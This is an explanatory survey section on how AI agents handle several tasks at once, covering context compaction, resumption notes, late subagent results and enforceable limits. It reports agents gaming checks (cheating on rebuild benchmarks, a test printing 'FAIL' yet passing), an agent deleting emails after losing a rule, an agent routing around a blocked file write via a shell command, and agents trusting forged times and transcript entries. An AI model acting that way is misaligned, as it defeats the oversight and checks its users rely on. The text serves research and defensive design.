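More capable models lose fewer instructions but still lose some. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, including one against using the internet. The first summary of an agent's context dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two, because later summaries drew on earlier ones that had already lost rules. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

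They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 19% of these overall, but the kind of instruction mattered a great deal:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What to leave alone | 37% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue a billing repair after losing the instruction to leave the records alone. It can also recover much of what it was building by rereading its files, but that instruction may exist only in the conversation. This is why compaction barely changed most of the agents' scores on benchmark tasks, even though it removed their rules.

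Losing a rule doesn't always change what an agent does. In the program-rebuilding tests, the agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began. The inbox experiment is better evidence of harm, because the agent deleted emails only after its context had been compacted.

### Labels, lists and separate contexts

Developers have several ways to keep tasks apart, and the stronger ones also cut the agent off from information it may need.

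| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Applying a message to the wrong task | Nothing |
| A written list of tasks and rules | Losing a task or a rule during compaction | Nothing, but it protects only what is on the list |
| A fresh context for each task | One task's text influencing another | Facts from one task that matter to another |
| A subagent with a fresh context | The same, and filling the main context with details | Anything the main agent leaves out of its instructions |
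| A subagent with a copy of the context | Filling the main context with details | Nothing at the start |

A label can be as simple as "About the flight:" at the start of a message. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested a similar signal by joining unrelated conversations and asking ten models to identify each change of topic and list any earlier messages that still mattered. Every model was better at spotting changes when a phrase signalled them. But models that spotted a change didn't always set the old topic aside. On casual conversations, GPT-4o-mini was among the best at detecting changes, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant at every change without the signal and at 97% of changes with it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so at 31% of changes without the signal and 18% with it.

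Shi and colleagues required agents to label every tool call with a task's identifier, but some still called tools that belonged to another task. Labels are worth having because they take almost no effort, but the model still processes everything in its context.

A written list protects against forgetting. The harness stores it outside the conversation and puts it back into the context after each compaction. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asked models to track a changing situation over 100 exchanges. With the full history in the context, accuracy collapsed within about 20 exchanges, but a checked summary of the current state preserved accuracy.

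The same approach works for standing instructions. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any such instructions to a separate list, which the harness added to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions. When a model had to choose between an action that obeyed an instruction and one that didn't, it obeyed at least 93% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, little better than chance.

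For an agent with several goals, the list would also need to show which task each rule belongs to and when it expires. If a rule is recorded only as "don't change anything until the user has checked", it will keep blocking the billing repair long after the developer has checked the calendar.

Harness designers disagree about whether every model needs a task list. The DeepSeek Harness includes a task-list tool (*UnityBench-Mini3D*, 2026). The developers of another harness, deepagents, removed theirs from the default setup and kept it as an option for one model (*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, 2026).

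Starting each task in a fresh context removes all unrelated text. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an early experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which a model answered questions about short stories perfectly when each story had its own context. Its accuracy fell as more stories accumulated in one context. Deleting the older stories helped, but summarising them didn't.

Some programmers already work this way. *Glite ARF* (2026) describes a research project in which a person opened a new session for each task and ran up to twelve at once, each with its own copy of the files. The person has to remember what each session is doing and carry information between them.

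If a session's context doesn't include the billing repair, the agent could also have no sign that the records use two date formats when it sends out the March invoices. *When Context Hurts* (2026) found that shared context made teams of agents better at some design tasks and worse at others, so keeping contexts separate doesn't always help.

Tian and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of both. Their system starts every task's context with the same text about the project and its conventions. A quick classifier sends each new message to the context it seems to belong to, and prompts the user when the match is uncertain. With DeepSeek-V4.1, this system completed 75% of 150 trials, compared with 66% for a single context, but used about 40% more tokens. With two smaller models, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, the single context had the higher estimated success rate overall, although the separate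 contexts still did better when one task had a read-only restriction.

Subagents separate tasks without requiring the user to manage several sessions. An ordinary subagent, like the voice assistant's backend agent, receives only what the main agent puts in its instructions. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the main agent therefore has to specify the task correctly. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends stating the exact question, the files and actions allowed, the form of the answer, what counts as success, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

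Delegation can make an agent more thorough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 runs in which agents had to use subagents with 600 in which they couldn't. Agents that had subagents read more of the material they were reviewing and reported more of the items researchers had planted in it.

Handing over a task that the agent has already discussed with the user is riskier. Tian and colleagues' agent normally clarified a request with the user and then did the work in the same context. They compared this with a version that wrote a summary and passed it to a fresh context. On 11 tasks that depended on such a conversation, the original version succeeded 9 times and the altered version 3 times.

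Some harnesses, including Claude Code and the DeepSeek Harness, also offer a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the main agent's context. A fork keeps the whole conversation, but that includes the other tasks. If the developer's "Don't change anything" is in the main context, it is also in the fork's.

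## Resuming paused work and using late results

Suppose the agent leaves the billing repair at 11:00 to arrange the trip to Lisbon and returns to the repair at 13:00. While it was away, a subagent finished testing the March invoices, and the developer then rewrote part of the code that prints them. The agent has to resume its own work where it stopped and decide how far to rely on a test report about code that has since changed.

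### What the agent has to recover

Before it continues, the agent needs four kinds of information:

| What it needs | In the billing repair | Where it might find it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal as it now stands | Fix the printing and leave the records alone | The conversation or a note |
| The work already done | Half the records converted, some of them changed back | The files and records themselves |
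| What it has promised | The accountant will have the invoices by three | Sent emails, the conversation or a note |
| Which checks still hold | The printing test passed at 10:40 | Test logs, compared with later changes |

The agent can recover most of the finished work by inspecting it. Promises are easier to lose because a summary can omit them, just as it can omit a user's rules. Saving the whole conversation to disk doesn't reliably prevent this. Salle and colleagues tried it, including the file's location in the summary, and no model did clearly better. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

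The most recent saved state may also be the wrong place to resume. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves version A of a document, which passes a required check, and then version B, which fails it. A tool call then fails and the work stops. Starting again would waste the good work in A, and resuming from the latest save would build on a version that failed the check. The agent should return to A, as long as A's approval hasn't expired.

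The agent also has to choose a safe next step. It can repeat a call that only reads a file, but repeating one that may have sent a payment before failing could send the payment twice. When no combination of starting point and next step is acceptable, the agent should stop and ask. The agent might have resumed from B and repaired the damage later, so a good final document doesn't prove that it chose well. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules in their tests, so the results don't show whether an agent could work out for itself which version to trust.

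Agents can also confuse restoring access to information with reading it again. In a case from *SWE-Shift* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was adding an entry to a list of software dependencies when its source of evidence about the task went out of date. It switched the source back to the current version and got a reply confirming the switch. It then edited the code correctly and ran the tests, but never fetched the current evidence.

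### Rereading the history or reading a note

The obvious way to resume a paused task is to give the model the task's whole history again. Nothing is missing as long as the history fits in the context, but the model has more text to process with every hour of earlier work.

A pause also makes rereading more expensive. Model providers temporarily store the results of processing recent text in a prompt cache. If the next request begins with the same text, they usually charge about a tenth of the normal price for that text. *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays* (Khailo, 2026) measured how long the cache lasts while an agent is idle. Anthropic's lasted five minutes but was gone by six. DeepSeek's lasted up to about ten minutes and OpenAI's up to about half an hour, while Google's followed no clear pattern. On Anthropic's service, an agent that resumes after ten minutes pays 12.5 times as much to reread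 its history as one that resumes after four.

A harness can prevent this by resending the history at intervals, before the provider discards the results. Suppose it resends every *τ* minutes, reading stored text costs a fraction *r* of the normal price, and processing the text afresh costs *w* times the normal price. Resending then saves money for pauses of up to about

*τ*(*w*/*r* − 1)

At Anthropic's July 2026 prices, with stored results refreshed every four minutes, the break-even time is 4 × (1.25/0.1 − 1) = 46 minutes. If the agent is waiting for someone who has gone home for the night, it is cheaper to let the stored results lapse.

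Alternatively, the agent can write a short note before it pauses and resume from that. Hunt and colleagues tested this in a pilot for the Agent Board, which is part of a harness their company sells. They ran their pilots in simulation with one small language model, not on the product. In this pilot, an agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time and discovered along the way a setting it had to keep using. It then started a long job and ended its turn. When it resumed, it had to state the job's identifier, the number of tables moved, the next table and the setting.

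| What the agent resumed from | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Note that had to list the four facts | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Note with contents left to the agent | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Vague note, or none | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With 200 tables, the agent's note nearly always left out something its reader needed, even though the agent had the information that the reader wouldn't see the conversation. In 17 of the 19 failures, only the number of tables moved was missing. A note can therefore replace the history, but only if somebody decides in advance what it must contain, which is harder for a billing repair than for a test with four known questions.

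The savings are also smaller once the tokens used to write the note are counted. After 200 tables, the agent read 639 tokens to resume from a note with the full list of facts and 8,308 to resume from its history. However, the total for a single resumption was 10,978 tokens with the note and 9,401 without it. On these figures, the note would save tokens overall only if the agent resumed from it more than once.

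In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) provide independent evidence from more realistic work. They interrupted a coding agent on 75 software tasks, at up to three points in each, and had a second agent take over. The second agent always received the partly changed files and the original request, and in some runs it also received information about the first agent's work. The table gives the results when the open model Qwen3.6-27B served as both agents.

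| Information about the earlier work | Median actions and results | Median input tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Full history | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Summary | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Note with fixed fields | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

An agent with only the files had the least to read at the start but used the most tokens overall, because it repeated tests and had to work out why the first agent had changed each file. An agent with the full history took the fewest steps, but its opening text was about nine times as long as that of an agent with a note. Two other models, Gemma and Devstral, also took fewer steps with any of the three kinds of information. Notes clearly increased the number of tasks solved only for Devstral, and the small gains for the other two models could be chance. The token counts leave out the tokens used to write the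 notes.

Neither notes with fixed fields nor free-form summaries were always better. In one task, the note with fixed fields named the relevant test and the doubts about the unfinished repair, and only the agent that received it succeeded. In another, the note with fixed fields left it unclear whether a test had passed, and the agent that received it failed while the one with a free-form summary succeeded. Some agents also kept following a mistaken interpretation in their notes.

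In the fixed-field version, software filled in some entries from the logs, including which files had changed and the last test result. The model wrote the rest, such as what remained uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next. This division would have helped in the table-moving test, because a program can count the tables without relying on the model to mention the total. An office agent's note would also need fields for promises and approvals, with the date each approval expires.

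### Waiting without running

An agent often pauses because it can't do anything until a job finishes or a person replies. It could keep checking, but each check requires the model to run. It could also leave a tool call open until the answer comes, which works for short waits but fails if the harness cuts off long calls. The Agent Board offers a third way:

1. The agent starts the job and posts a task that says what it is waiting for and what it will do next.
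2. It asks the board to notify it when someone updates the task, and ends its turn. Nothing of the agent is now running.
3. When the job finishes, the harness tells the Board Keeper, which posts the outcome in the tasks that were waiting for it.
4. The post triggers the notification, which starts the agent's next turn.

If a job finishes just before the agent asks to be notified, the agent could wait forever for an event that has already happened. To prevent this, the Board Keeper checks its recorded events each time it receives a new notification request.

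Belief-desire-intention agents faced a version of this problem when researchers began using them in robots, whose actions can take minutes. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), most programming languages for these agents either froze the whole agent until an action ended or left the programmer to track the action's progress. Researchers proposed suspending only the goal that the action served. Each action would have explicit conditions for success, failure and being cut short, and the agent could monitor these conditions while working on other goals.

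Hunt and colleagues measured how waiting affects token use by having an agent wait for a simulated job that took between ten minutes and a day. The table shows the average number of tokens per task.

| Method | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 15 minutes, keeping the full history | 273 | 925 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Check every 15 minutes, reading only the current status | 198 | 626 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
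| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 897 | 923 |
| Separate script that calls the agent once | 203 | 204 | 205 | 212 |

The board's cost stayed flat however long the job took. After a day, checking with the full history cost about 165 times as much as the board, and 557 times as much as it had at ten minutes. Hunt and colleagues mistakenly also give 165-fold as the growth over time. The cost rises quickly because each check adds to the history and the next check rereads all of it. In *n* checks, the model reads about *n*(*n* + 1)/2 entries, so doubling a long wait roughly quadruples the cost.

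For waits of an hour or more, the simplest method, a script that watches the job and calls the agent when it ends, used the fewest tokens. It used less than a quarter as many as the board because nobody had to write a note or read the board. Hunt and colleagues report this result although it doesn't favour their product. They argue that the board has other advantages: people can write conditions in ordinary language, and other agents and people can read the record. A script can detect that a file has finished loading, but someone has to write a new script for each kind of event.

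The board's approach depends on the Board Keeper matching events to waiting tasks correctly. In a third pilot, it read 300 simulated boards, each with a handful of waiting tasks and a decoy, such as a job that removes duplicate customers when the agent is waiting for one that adds customer details. It never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 (3.6%) of the 250 agents it should have woken. A method that looked for matching words missed 132.

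A missed wake-up can leave an agent waiting indefinitely, which is worse than the single turn wasted by a false one. If each wait has a 3.6% chance of failing and the failures are independent, a task with ten waits has about a 31% chance of at least one failure. These boards were also easy, with at most seven waiting tasks. A sensible harness would add a time limit to every wait, so that an agent whose notification never comes eventually wakes and checks for itself.

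*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a test mostly by Microsoft researchers, supports the general idea of waiting without running the agent. It gave agents 100 monitoring tasks on simulated websites, such as applying for a job when a suitable advertisement appears. One version of the agent could only sleep for a chosen time and look again. The other had a tool that compared the page's text every second and ran the model only when something new appeared. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on tasks lasting up to 40 minutes.

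| | Sleep and look again | Wait for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median delay after the event | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

The agent that slept reacted slightly sooner but cost nearly ten times as much. It often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time. In most of its failures, it gave up too early, sometimes reporting that the event hadn't happened yet. The other agent still had a tool call open while it waited, so the comparison doesn't test the board's method of ending the turn.

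### A worker that stops may not have succeeded

When a subagent stops, the main agent has to find out whether the work is done. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 real delegations from their own use of the board, most of them requests to turn a document's source files into a PDF. Thirteen ended normally. The other three ended in errors, but the board recorded them as "done".

In one of them, the subagent worked for nearly six minutes and produced some files, but crashed before writing the report the main agent had requested. A reply file recorded that the subagent had stopped without an answer. But the task's status did not show the crash, because the board's software sets a delegated task to "done" whenever the subagent stops, whatever the reason. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate how often subagents fail, but the same rule would hide any failure of this kind. An agent using the board should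 therefore check that the report exists before relying on "done".

The voice harness in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* records finishing a task and delivering its result as separate events. If a result doesn't reach the user, the harness can send it again without redoing the work, so a flight isn't booked twice, for example. If the user corrects a preference while a background process is still updating it in the harness's memory, a version check stops the late update from overwriting the correction.

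### A passed test that no longer counts

A result can be correct when a subagent produces it and wrong to rely on when it arrives. Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Async-RBench*, illustrate this with a main agent that is preparing a new release of some software with three subagents:

1. Subagent A writes a repair and reports that the tests pass.
2. Subagent C sets up the server.
3. Subagent B cleans up the repository, the shared collection of code, and this changes the code that A tested.

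A's report was true when A wrote it, but it doesn't cover the code after the cleanup. B reports only that the cleanup is finished, and the main agent gets no warning that the earlier test no longer counts. If the main agent relies on that test, it will release untested code.

The main agent should adapt the repair to the cleaned-up code and rerun the affected tests. It should keep the server as C set it up, because the cleanup didn't affect the server. Restarting everything would also produce tested code, but it would waste finished work and might repeat actions that should happen only once.

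A correct response therefore includes leaving valid work alone, but agents don't always do this. In the takeover tests by KC and Budathoki, the first agent had already solved the task at 61 of the 181 points of interruption, so the second only had to preserve the solution. When Devstral received only the files, the task was still solved at the end in 77% of these cases, compared with 98% when it received a summary of the earlier work.

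### How nine agents handled late results

*Async-RBench*, published in October 2026, tests this problem with 200 tasks, 25 in each of eight scenarios. The tasks come from existing tests of coding, computer use and teamwork. Subagents work at the same time in separate workspaces while the main agent keeps working. Software withholds each result until the main agent reaches a suitable point, such as after it has used an earlier report, so that every main agent tested faces roughly the same situation.

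Each task has a hidden list of requirements for one particular late result. The requirements cover what the agent must change, what it must preserve, what it must avoid doing and what it must check again. The agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of the four that applies, and *P* is their average. *Q*, also from 0 to 1, measures whether the final outcome is right. The overall score is

100 × (*P* + *Q*)/2

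In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a late result added requirements for speed and memory. The model included them and kept the original goals, but never checked the revised proposal. No prohibited action applied, so *P* was (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or two thirds. The final proposal met every requirement, so *Q* was 1, but the missing check lowered the score to 83.3.

Zeng and colleagues tested nine agents, each built on a different model, and ran every task three times. Overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash High to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.

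| Late result | Example | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative but delayed | An invoice's official details arrive after the agent has checked its summary | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Stale | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Conflicting | New evidence about a slow database arrives after the agent has ranked the causes | 31.2 | 41.5 |
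| Duplicate | A completion message arrives again after the agent has used it | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| Partial, then complete | Parts of two spreadsheets arrive before the full merged table | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| Subagent failure | A subagent turns down its share of a set of deliveries | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| Wider scope | A soundtrack for a whole slideshow arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | 57.5 | 69.4 |
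| Slow but critical | A key diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run at once | 60.7 | 85.9 |

The requirements could be met. For three of the agents, Zeng and colleagues replaced the response with programs written for each late result, which scored between 96 and 99. Continuations that the same models had written without seeing the late result scored between 4 and 16. These scores were above zero because an agent that ignores a result may still preserve valid work by accident.

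Scores were lowest for duplicates and failed subagents. A duplicate contains no new information, so the agent mainly has to leave its work as it is. It needs a record of which results it has already used, much as the robot nursemaid needed one of the reports it had handled. When a subagent fails, the main agent has to redo or reassign the subagent's part and keep the rest.

These two low scores don't prove that agents are bad at leaving work alone. Zeng and colleagues gave a zero both to agents that ignored the late result and to agents that ended their run before it arrived. A duplicate can arrive only after the original, when the agent may be about to finish, so early endings could account for part of the 8.6. The scenarios also used different tasks, some of which may have been harder.

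Agents that handle late results well don't always complete the task. Qwen3.7 Plus ranked third on the response score but seventh on tasks completed. In a sample of 106 runs, the most common fault was an unreliable check. One agent wrote a test that would print "FAIL" if it found an error but still end as though the code had passed.

### Results one by one or all together

Zeng and colleagues also found that the main agent completed 26.0% of tasks on average when it received subagents' results one by one, compared with 29.7% when it received them all together after every subagent had stopped. All nine agents did worse with one-by-one delivery, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and eight of them used more tokens.

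Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. When results arrive one by one, an agent can stop before it has everything it needs. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still had one of the two required sets of plans. This ended the run and cancelled the subagent, so the agent never received those plans. When the same agent received both sets together, it passed. A harness could prevent this failure by keeping the run open while a required subagent is still working, but that wouldn't make the agent better at interpreting results.

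The subagents also ran again under each method, so the main agent didn't always receive the same material. Each task scored the response to only one late result, and software controlled the timing, so several results arriving at once in an office might cause other problems. In every test, the main agent and its subagents used the same model. Stronger models than these nine are now available and may well score higher.

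One possible remedy is to have agents rebuild the rest of their plan after every result. Zeng and colleagues told three of the agents to do this while keeping the work they had completed. Response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The researchers don't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the gain may have been small because the agents ignored the instruction or because their new plans contained the same mistakes.

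An instruction to replan also doesn't help the agent find which parts of its work a result affects. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends tying every check and approval to the version it was made for. When something changes, the agent can then withdraw and repeat only the checks that depended on it.

For code, software can work out much of this without a language model. The method in *Assay* (2026) links each claim, such as "the invoice printer works", to a fingerprint of the relevant code and all the code it depends on. If the printer uses a shared date library, an edit to that library changes the fingerprint, so the claim is out of date. A claim about the login page still holds if that page doesn't use the library.

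Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a check still holds, so *EA-Graph* (2026) sorts old checks into unaffected, affected and unprovable. Losing the proof isn't a reason to delete the work. In the repository example, this kind of record could have flagged A's test as soon as B's cleanup changed the code. It would be less help with the billing records, because *Assay* follows links between pieces of code, and changing the date format in a database doesn't alter those links.

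## What makes the behaviour predictable or unpredictable

Suppose the developer messages the agent at 9:20 to ask for the flight to Lisbon, while the agent is still reading the billing code. The agent books the flight, then finishes the repair. A week later, during a similar repair, the developer sends the same message at 9:50, when half of the records are in the new format. The first run is weak evidence of what the agent will do this time, because the request arrives at a different stage of the repair.

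An agent's behaviour can be predictable in three ways:

- It is *repeatable* if the same inputs always lead to the same actions.
- It is *bounded* if the outcome always stays within stated limits, such as spending no more than $500.
- It is *foreseeable* if a user can tell, before sending a message, what the message will do to the work under way.

### One kind without the others

A harness could make an agent repeatable by storing the model's reply to each context and reusing it whenever that exact context recurred. The agent might still react differently to "by noon" and "by midday", so the developer couldn't foresee the effect of a new message. Storing replies also wouldn't prevent the agent from spending $5,000.

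If the company's payment service rejects any charge above $500, that limits what the agent can spend on each charge, even if it picks a different airline each time. If the harness always queues new messages, the developer can predict that the flight search will start when the repair ends, but not which flight the agent will choose or its price.

Most users don't need an agent to behave repeatably, just as they don't need human assistants to. Engineers need repeatability to reproduce faults, but Steinder and Franke noted that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same input. An office agent also rarely gets the same inputs twice, because its inputs include every tool result and the time each message arrives.

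Some variation in agents' behaviour comes from the ordinary software they run on. *On the External Concurrency of Current BDI Frameworks for MAS* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2024) examines how belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents run on threads, which are sequences of instructions that an operating system schedules separately. If each agent has its own thread, the operating system may interleave the agents' actions in any order. The same group's shorter paper, *Concurrency Model of BDI Programming Frameworks* (2024), recommends a single thread for tests and reproducible simulations because it makes execution fully deterministic, though it gives up the speed of parallel hardware. If the agents use a language model, a single thread would remove the variation caused by scheduling, but the model's output could still vary.

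### Counting the orderings

Suppose one task has *m* steps and another has *n*, and each task's own steps stay in order. A schedule is then a row of *m* + *n* places, and choosing which *m* of them go to the first task settles the whole row. The number of possible schedules is

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)

If each task's steps must stay in order, the steps of two three-step tasks can be interleaved in 20 ways. For two ten-step tasks, the number is 184,756. Adding a third ten-step task raises it to about 5.55 trillion, which is about 30 million times as many.

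Many of these orderings have the same result. Reading the billing code and looking up flights don't affect each other, so an agent can do them in either order. If two tasks have nothing in common, swapping neighbouring steps like these can turn any ordering into any other, so all 184,756 have the same result.

If *a* steps of one task and *b* steps of the other use the same file, and the remaining steps share nothing, only the order of those *a* + *b* steps affects the outcome. There are then at most (*a* + *b*)! / (*a*! *b*!) outcomes, which is 2 if each task uses the file once and 20 if each uses it three times. The full count is therefore an upper bound on the number of outcomes that ordering alone can produce.

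This argument assumes that the steps are fixed. When a language model handles both tasks in one context, swapping two steps changes the text it reads next, so it may choose different steps afterwards. Separate contexts prevent this, so more orderings are equivalent.

Rules about when to switch between tasks further reduce the number of possible orderings. Baiardi and colleagues give the example of an event loop, a single thread that takes short jobs from a queue in order of arrival. Two three-step programs could interleave in 20 ways on separate threads, but on an event loop they have only two possible orderings, because they strictly alternate and only the starting program can vary. A single interruption also allows fewer orderings than free interleaving. If an agent pauses a ten-step task once to complete a new goal, the new goal can go in only 11 places, including before the first step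 and after the last.

### Why recovering from failure makes testing harder

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) asked whether testing could show that a BDI agent will behave correctly. They counted the paths through an agent's program, meaning the different sequences of successful and failed actions it can produce. A strict standard requires testers to cover every path, which takes at least one test per path.

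Their calculation uses a goal-plan tree in which every goal has *j* possible plans, every plan above the bottom level has *k* smaller goals, and there are *d* levels of goals. If no action fails, the number of ways to achieve the top goal is

*j*^((*k*^*d* − 1)/(*k* − 1))

With two plans per goal, two smaller goals per plan and three levels, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible runs without failures. The tree of goals and plans contains 62 actions, and each of these runs performs 13 of them.

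When a plan fails, BDI agents commonly try another plan for the same goal. Allowing this raised the number of successful paths through the tree from 128 to 6,332,669,231,104, a much larger increase than Winikoff and Cranefield had expected.

Failure handling adds paths because the agent can try another plan when one fails. Suppose a goal has two plans, each with a single action, *a* or *b*. Without failure handling, the agent succeeds only if the first action it tries works, which gives two successful paths. Failure handling adds two more: *a* fails and then *b* works, or *b* fails and then *a* works. In a larger tree, a plan can fail at several points, and each goal's possibilities multiply with those of the goals around it. A tree with eight actions has 162 paths, of which 64 succeed and 98 fail. Winikoff and Cranefield ran that tree on JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and got exactly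 those 162 paths.

More paths don't make failure more likely. For a tree with three plans per goal, three smaller goals per plan and three levels, they calculated the chance that the top goal fails:

| Chance that an action fails | Without failure handling | With failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 0.006% |
| 5% | 72% | 0.81% |

Failure handling therefore makes it easier to predict whether the agent will succeed but harder to predict how. The remaining failures are rare and spread over an enormous number of paths, so testers are unlikely to find them. The table assumes that failures are independent and that an untried plan is always usable. If the agent instead has a 5% chance of finding no usable plan each time it needs one, the 0.81% rises to 12.8%.

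Real agents have less regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a business-process application from the carmaker Daimler. Its 57 goals gave 294,912 successful paths without failure handling. Failure handling raised this to between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions they assumed in each plan. They concluded that testing a whole BDI system can't provide assurance that it is correct. Avoiding failure handling would reduce the number of paths but make the agent fragile. They suggest treating an agent more like a pilot, whose training and exams also can't cover every situation, and adding safeguards such as a co-pilot.

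One objection is that covering every path is too strict a standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeats the analysis with branch coverage, which requires the tests to take each branch of the program at least once. The tree with trillions of paths then needs only 141 tests, and the most that any of the four trees needs is 10,777. Turning off failure handling no longer reduces the number of tests much. In three of the four cases, the agent still needs more tests than an ordinary program of the same size with a realistic amount of error handling.

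Branch coverage is feasible but generally considered a minimum. It can miss faults that depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a test that converts a clean database gives little evidence about whether the agent can convert one that a failed attempt has left in two formats.

Neither count applies directly to an agent built on a language model, because it has no written tree whose branches a tester could list. But such an agent also tries other approaches when a step fails, so it may often reach its goal by a route nobody has tested. Both analyses cover one goal at a time. Winikoff and Cranefield note that working on several goals at once adds interleavings, and they leave for future work the question of which interleavings are equivalent.

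### Limits that hold whatever the model chooses

Designers can make some outcomes impossible even if testers can't check every path. Li and colleagues judge such protections by three criteria Anderson set for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every attempt to use a resource.

| Criterion | What it requires | Why a rule in the prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can bypass the check | It runs on every relevant action | The model may not follow the rule |
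| Nothing can tamper with the check | Whatever it governs can't change it | Text from a web page or email enters the same context and can override the rule |
| People can verify the check | It is small and simple enough to prove correct | Its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour people can't fully inspect |

Writing "Never spend more than $500" in the agent's instructions therefore meets none of the criteria. A payment service that rejects larger charges could meet all three if the agent has no other way to pay. According to Li and colleagues, training a model to rank its instructions only partly meets the first criterion and does not meet the other two.

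Prompt rules are still useful. A capable model may follow a rule in hundreds of consecutive runs, which is reliable enough for a rule about email style. But that record is evidence only of how often the model obeys under the conditions tested, and a company would want a guarantee for payments or deletions. Steinder and Franke make the same distinction when they argue that the platform must enforce what can only be requested in a prompt.

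Moving a check outside the model isn't enough if the agent can get around it. Li and colleagues found that when a coding agent's file tool refused to write to a protected location, the agent could make the same change with a shell command. A check may also rely on false information. When Li and colleagues put a forged date in a note, it changed no decision in 30 runs because the model looked at the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a forged time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A rule such as "change nothing before Friday" should therefore get the time from the harness, which the model can't control.

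The larger limitation is that these checks cover only tool calls, not the agent's reasons for making them. Suppose the March invoices are due at noon, but the agent spends the morning searching airline websites, paying $480 for the flight and filing the receipt. Every action is within its limits, but the invoices are late. Winikoff and Cranefield similarly distinguish success from correctness, since a traffic-control agent could achieve its goal by turning every light at a junction green.

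A designer who foresees a particular poor choice of goal can forbid it, just as a harness can block outgoing invoices while the records are in two formats. Nobody can write a rule for every poor choice, so outside checks can limit an agent's behaviour without making it predictable.

### What each design choice gains and costs

Designers can make other choices that limit how tasks mix or help people understand what happened.

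| Choice | What it makes more predictable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | When each task starts, and the state it starts from | Short or urgent requests wait for long tasks |
| Fixed switching points | The state in which the agent leaves a task | A new goal waits for the next point |
| A limit on accepted tasks | How many tasks can affect one another | Someone has to hold or refuse the rest |
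| Actions that are safe to repeat | The result of retrying after a failure | Tools and outside services have to support it |
| Asking before switching | What the new message will do | The user has to be available and pay attention |
| A log the agent can't edit | Nothing in advance, but people can establish what happened | Storage, and a second copy of private data |

The first three reduce the number of orderings. Two ten-step tasks have 184,756 orderings if the agent can switch after any step, 6 if it can switch only after every fifth step, and 2 if it has to finish one task before starting the other. Fixed switching points may therefore provide most of the benefit of finishing one task first, with shorter waits. But their placement matters more than their number. If a switching point falls halfway through a batch of records, switching there would reliably leave the database in two formats.

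An action is safe to repeat if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's date to March 3 is safe to repeat, but adding a day to the date isn't. A payment can be made safe to repeat if each payment has its own number and the bank ignores requests with a number it has already processed. The agent can then retry after a lost connection without paying twice. This limits the possible outcomes even when nobody can foresee where a failure will occur.

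The most direct way for an agent to make its behaviour predictable is to ask the user before switching tasks, particularly if the question describes the consequences: "Half the records are converted. Should I finish the other half first, which should take 20 minutes, or look for flights now?" But if the agent asks about every message, people may start approving without reading. So it makes sense to ask only when switching would leave work in a harmful state or put a deadline at risk.

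A log doesn't prevent errors, but without one, engineers can't tell whether an agent made a bad decision or its decision was recorded incorrectly. Li and colleagues found that coding agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify. When the researchers inserted a forged entry into a saved session, all three agents they tested loaded it on resuming as though the user had written it. A log that the agent can't modify would let the harness detect such a change.

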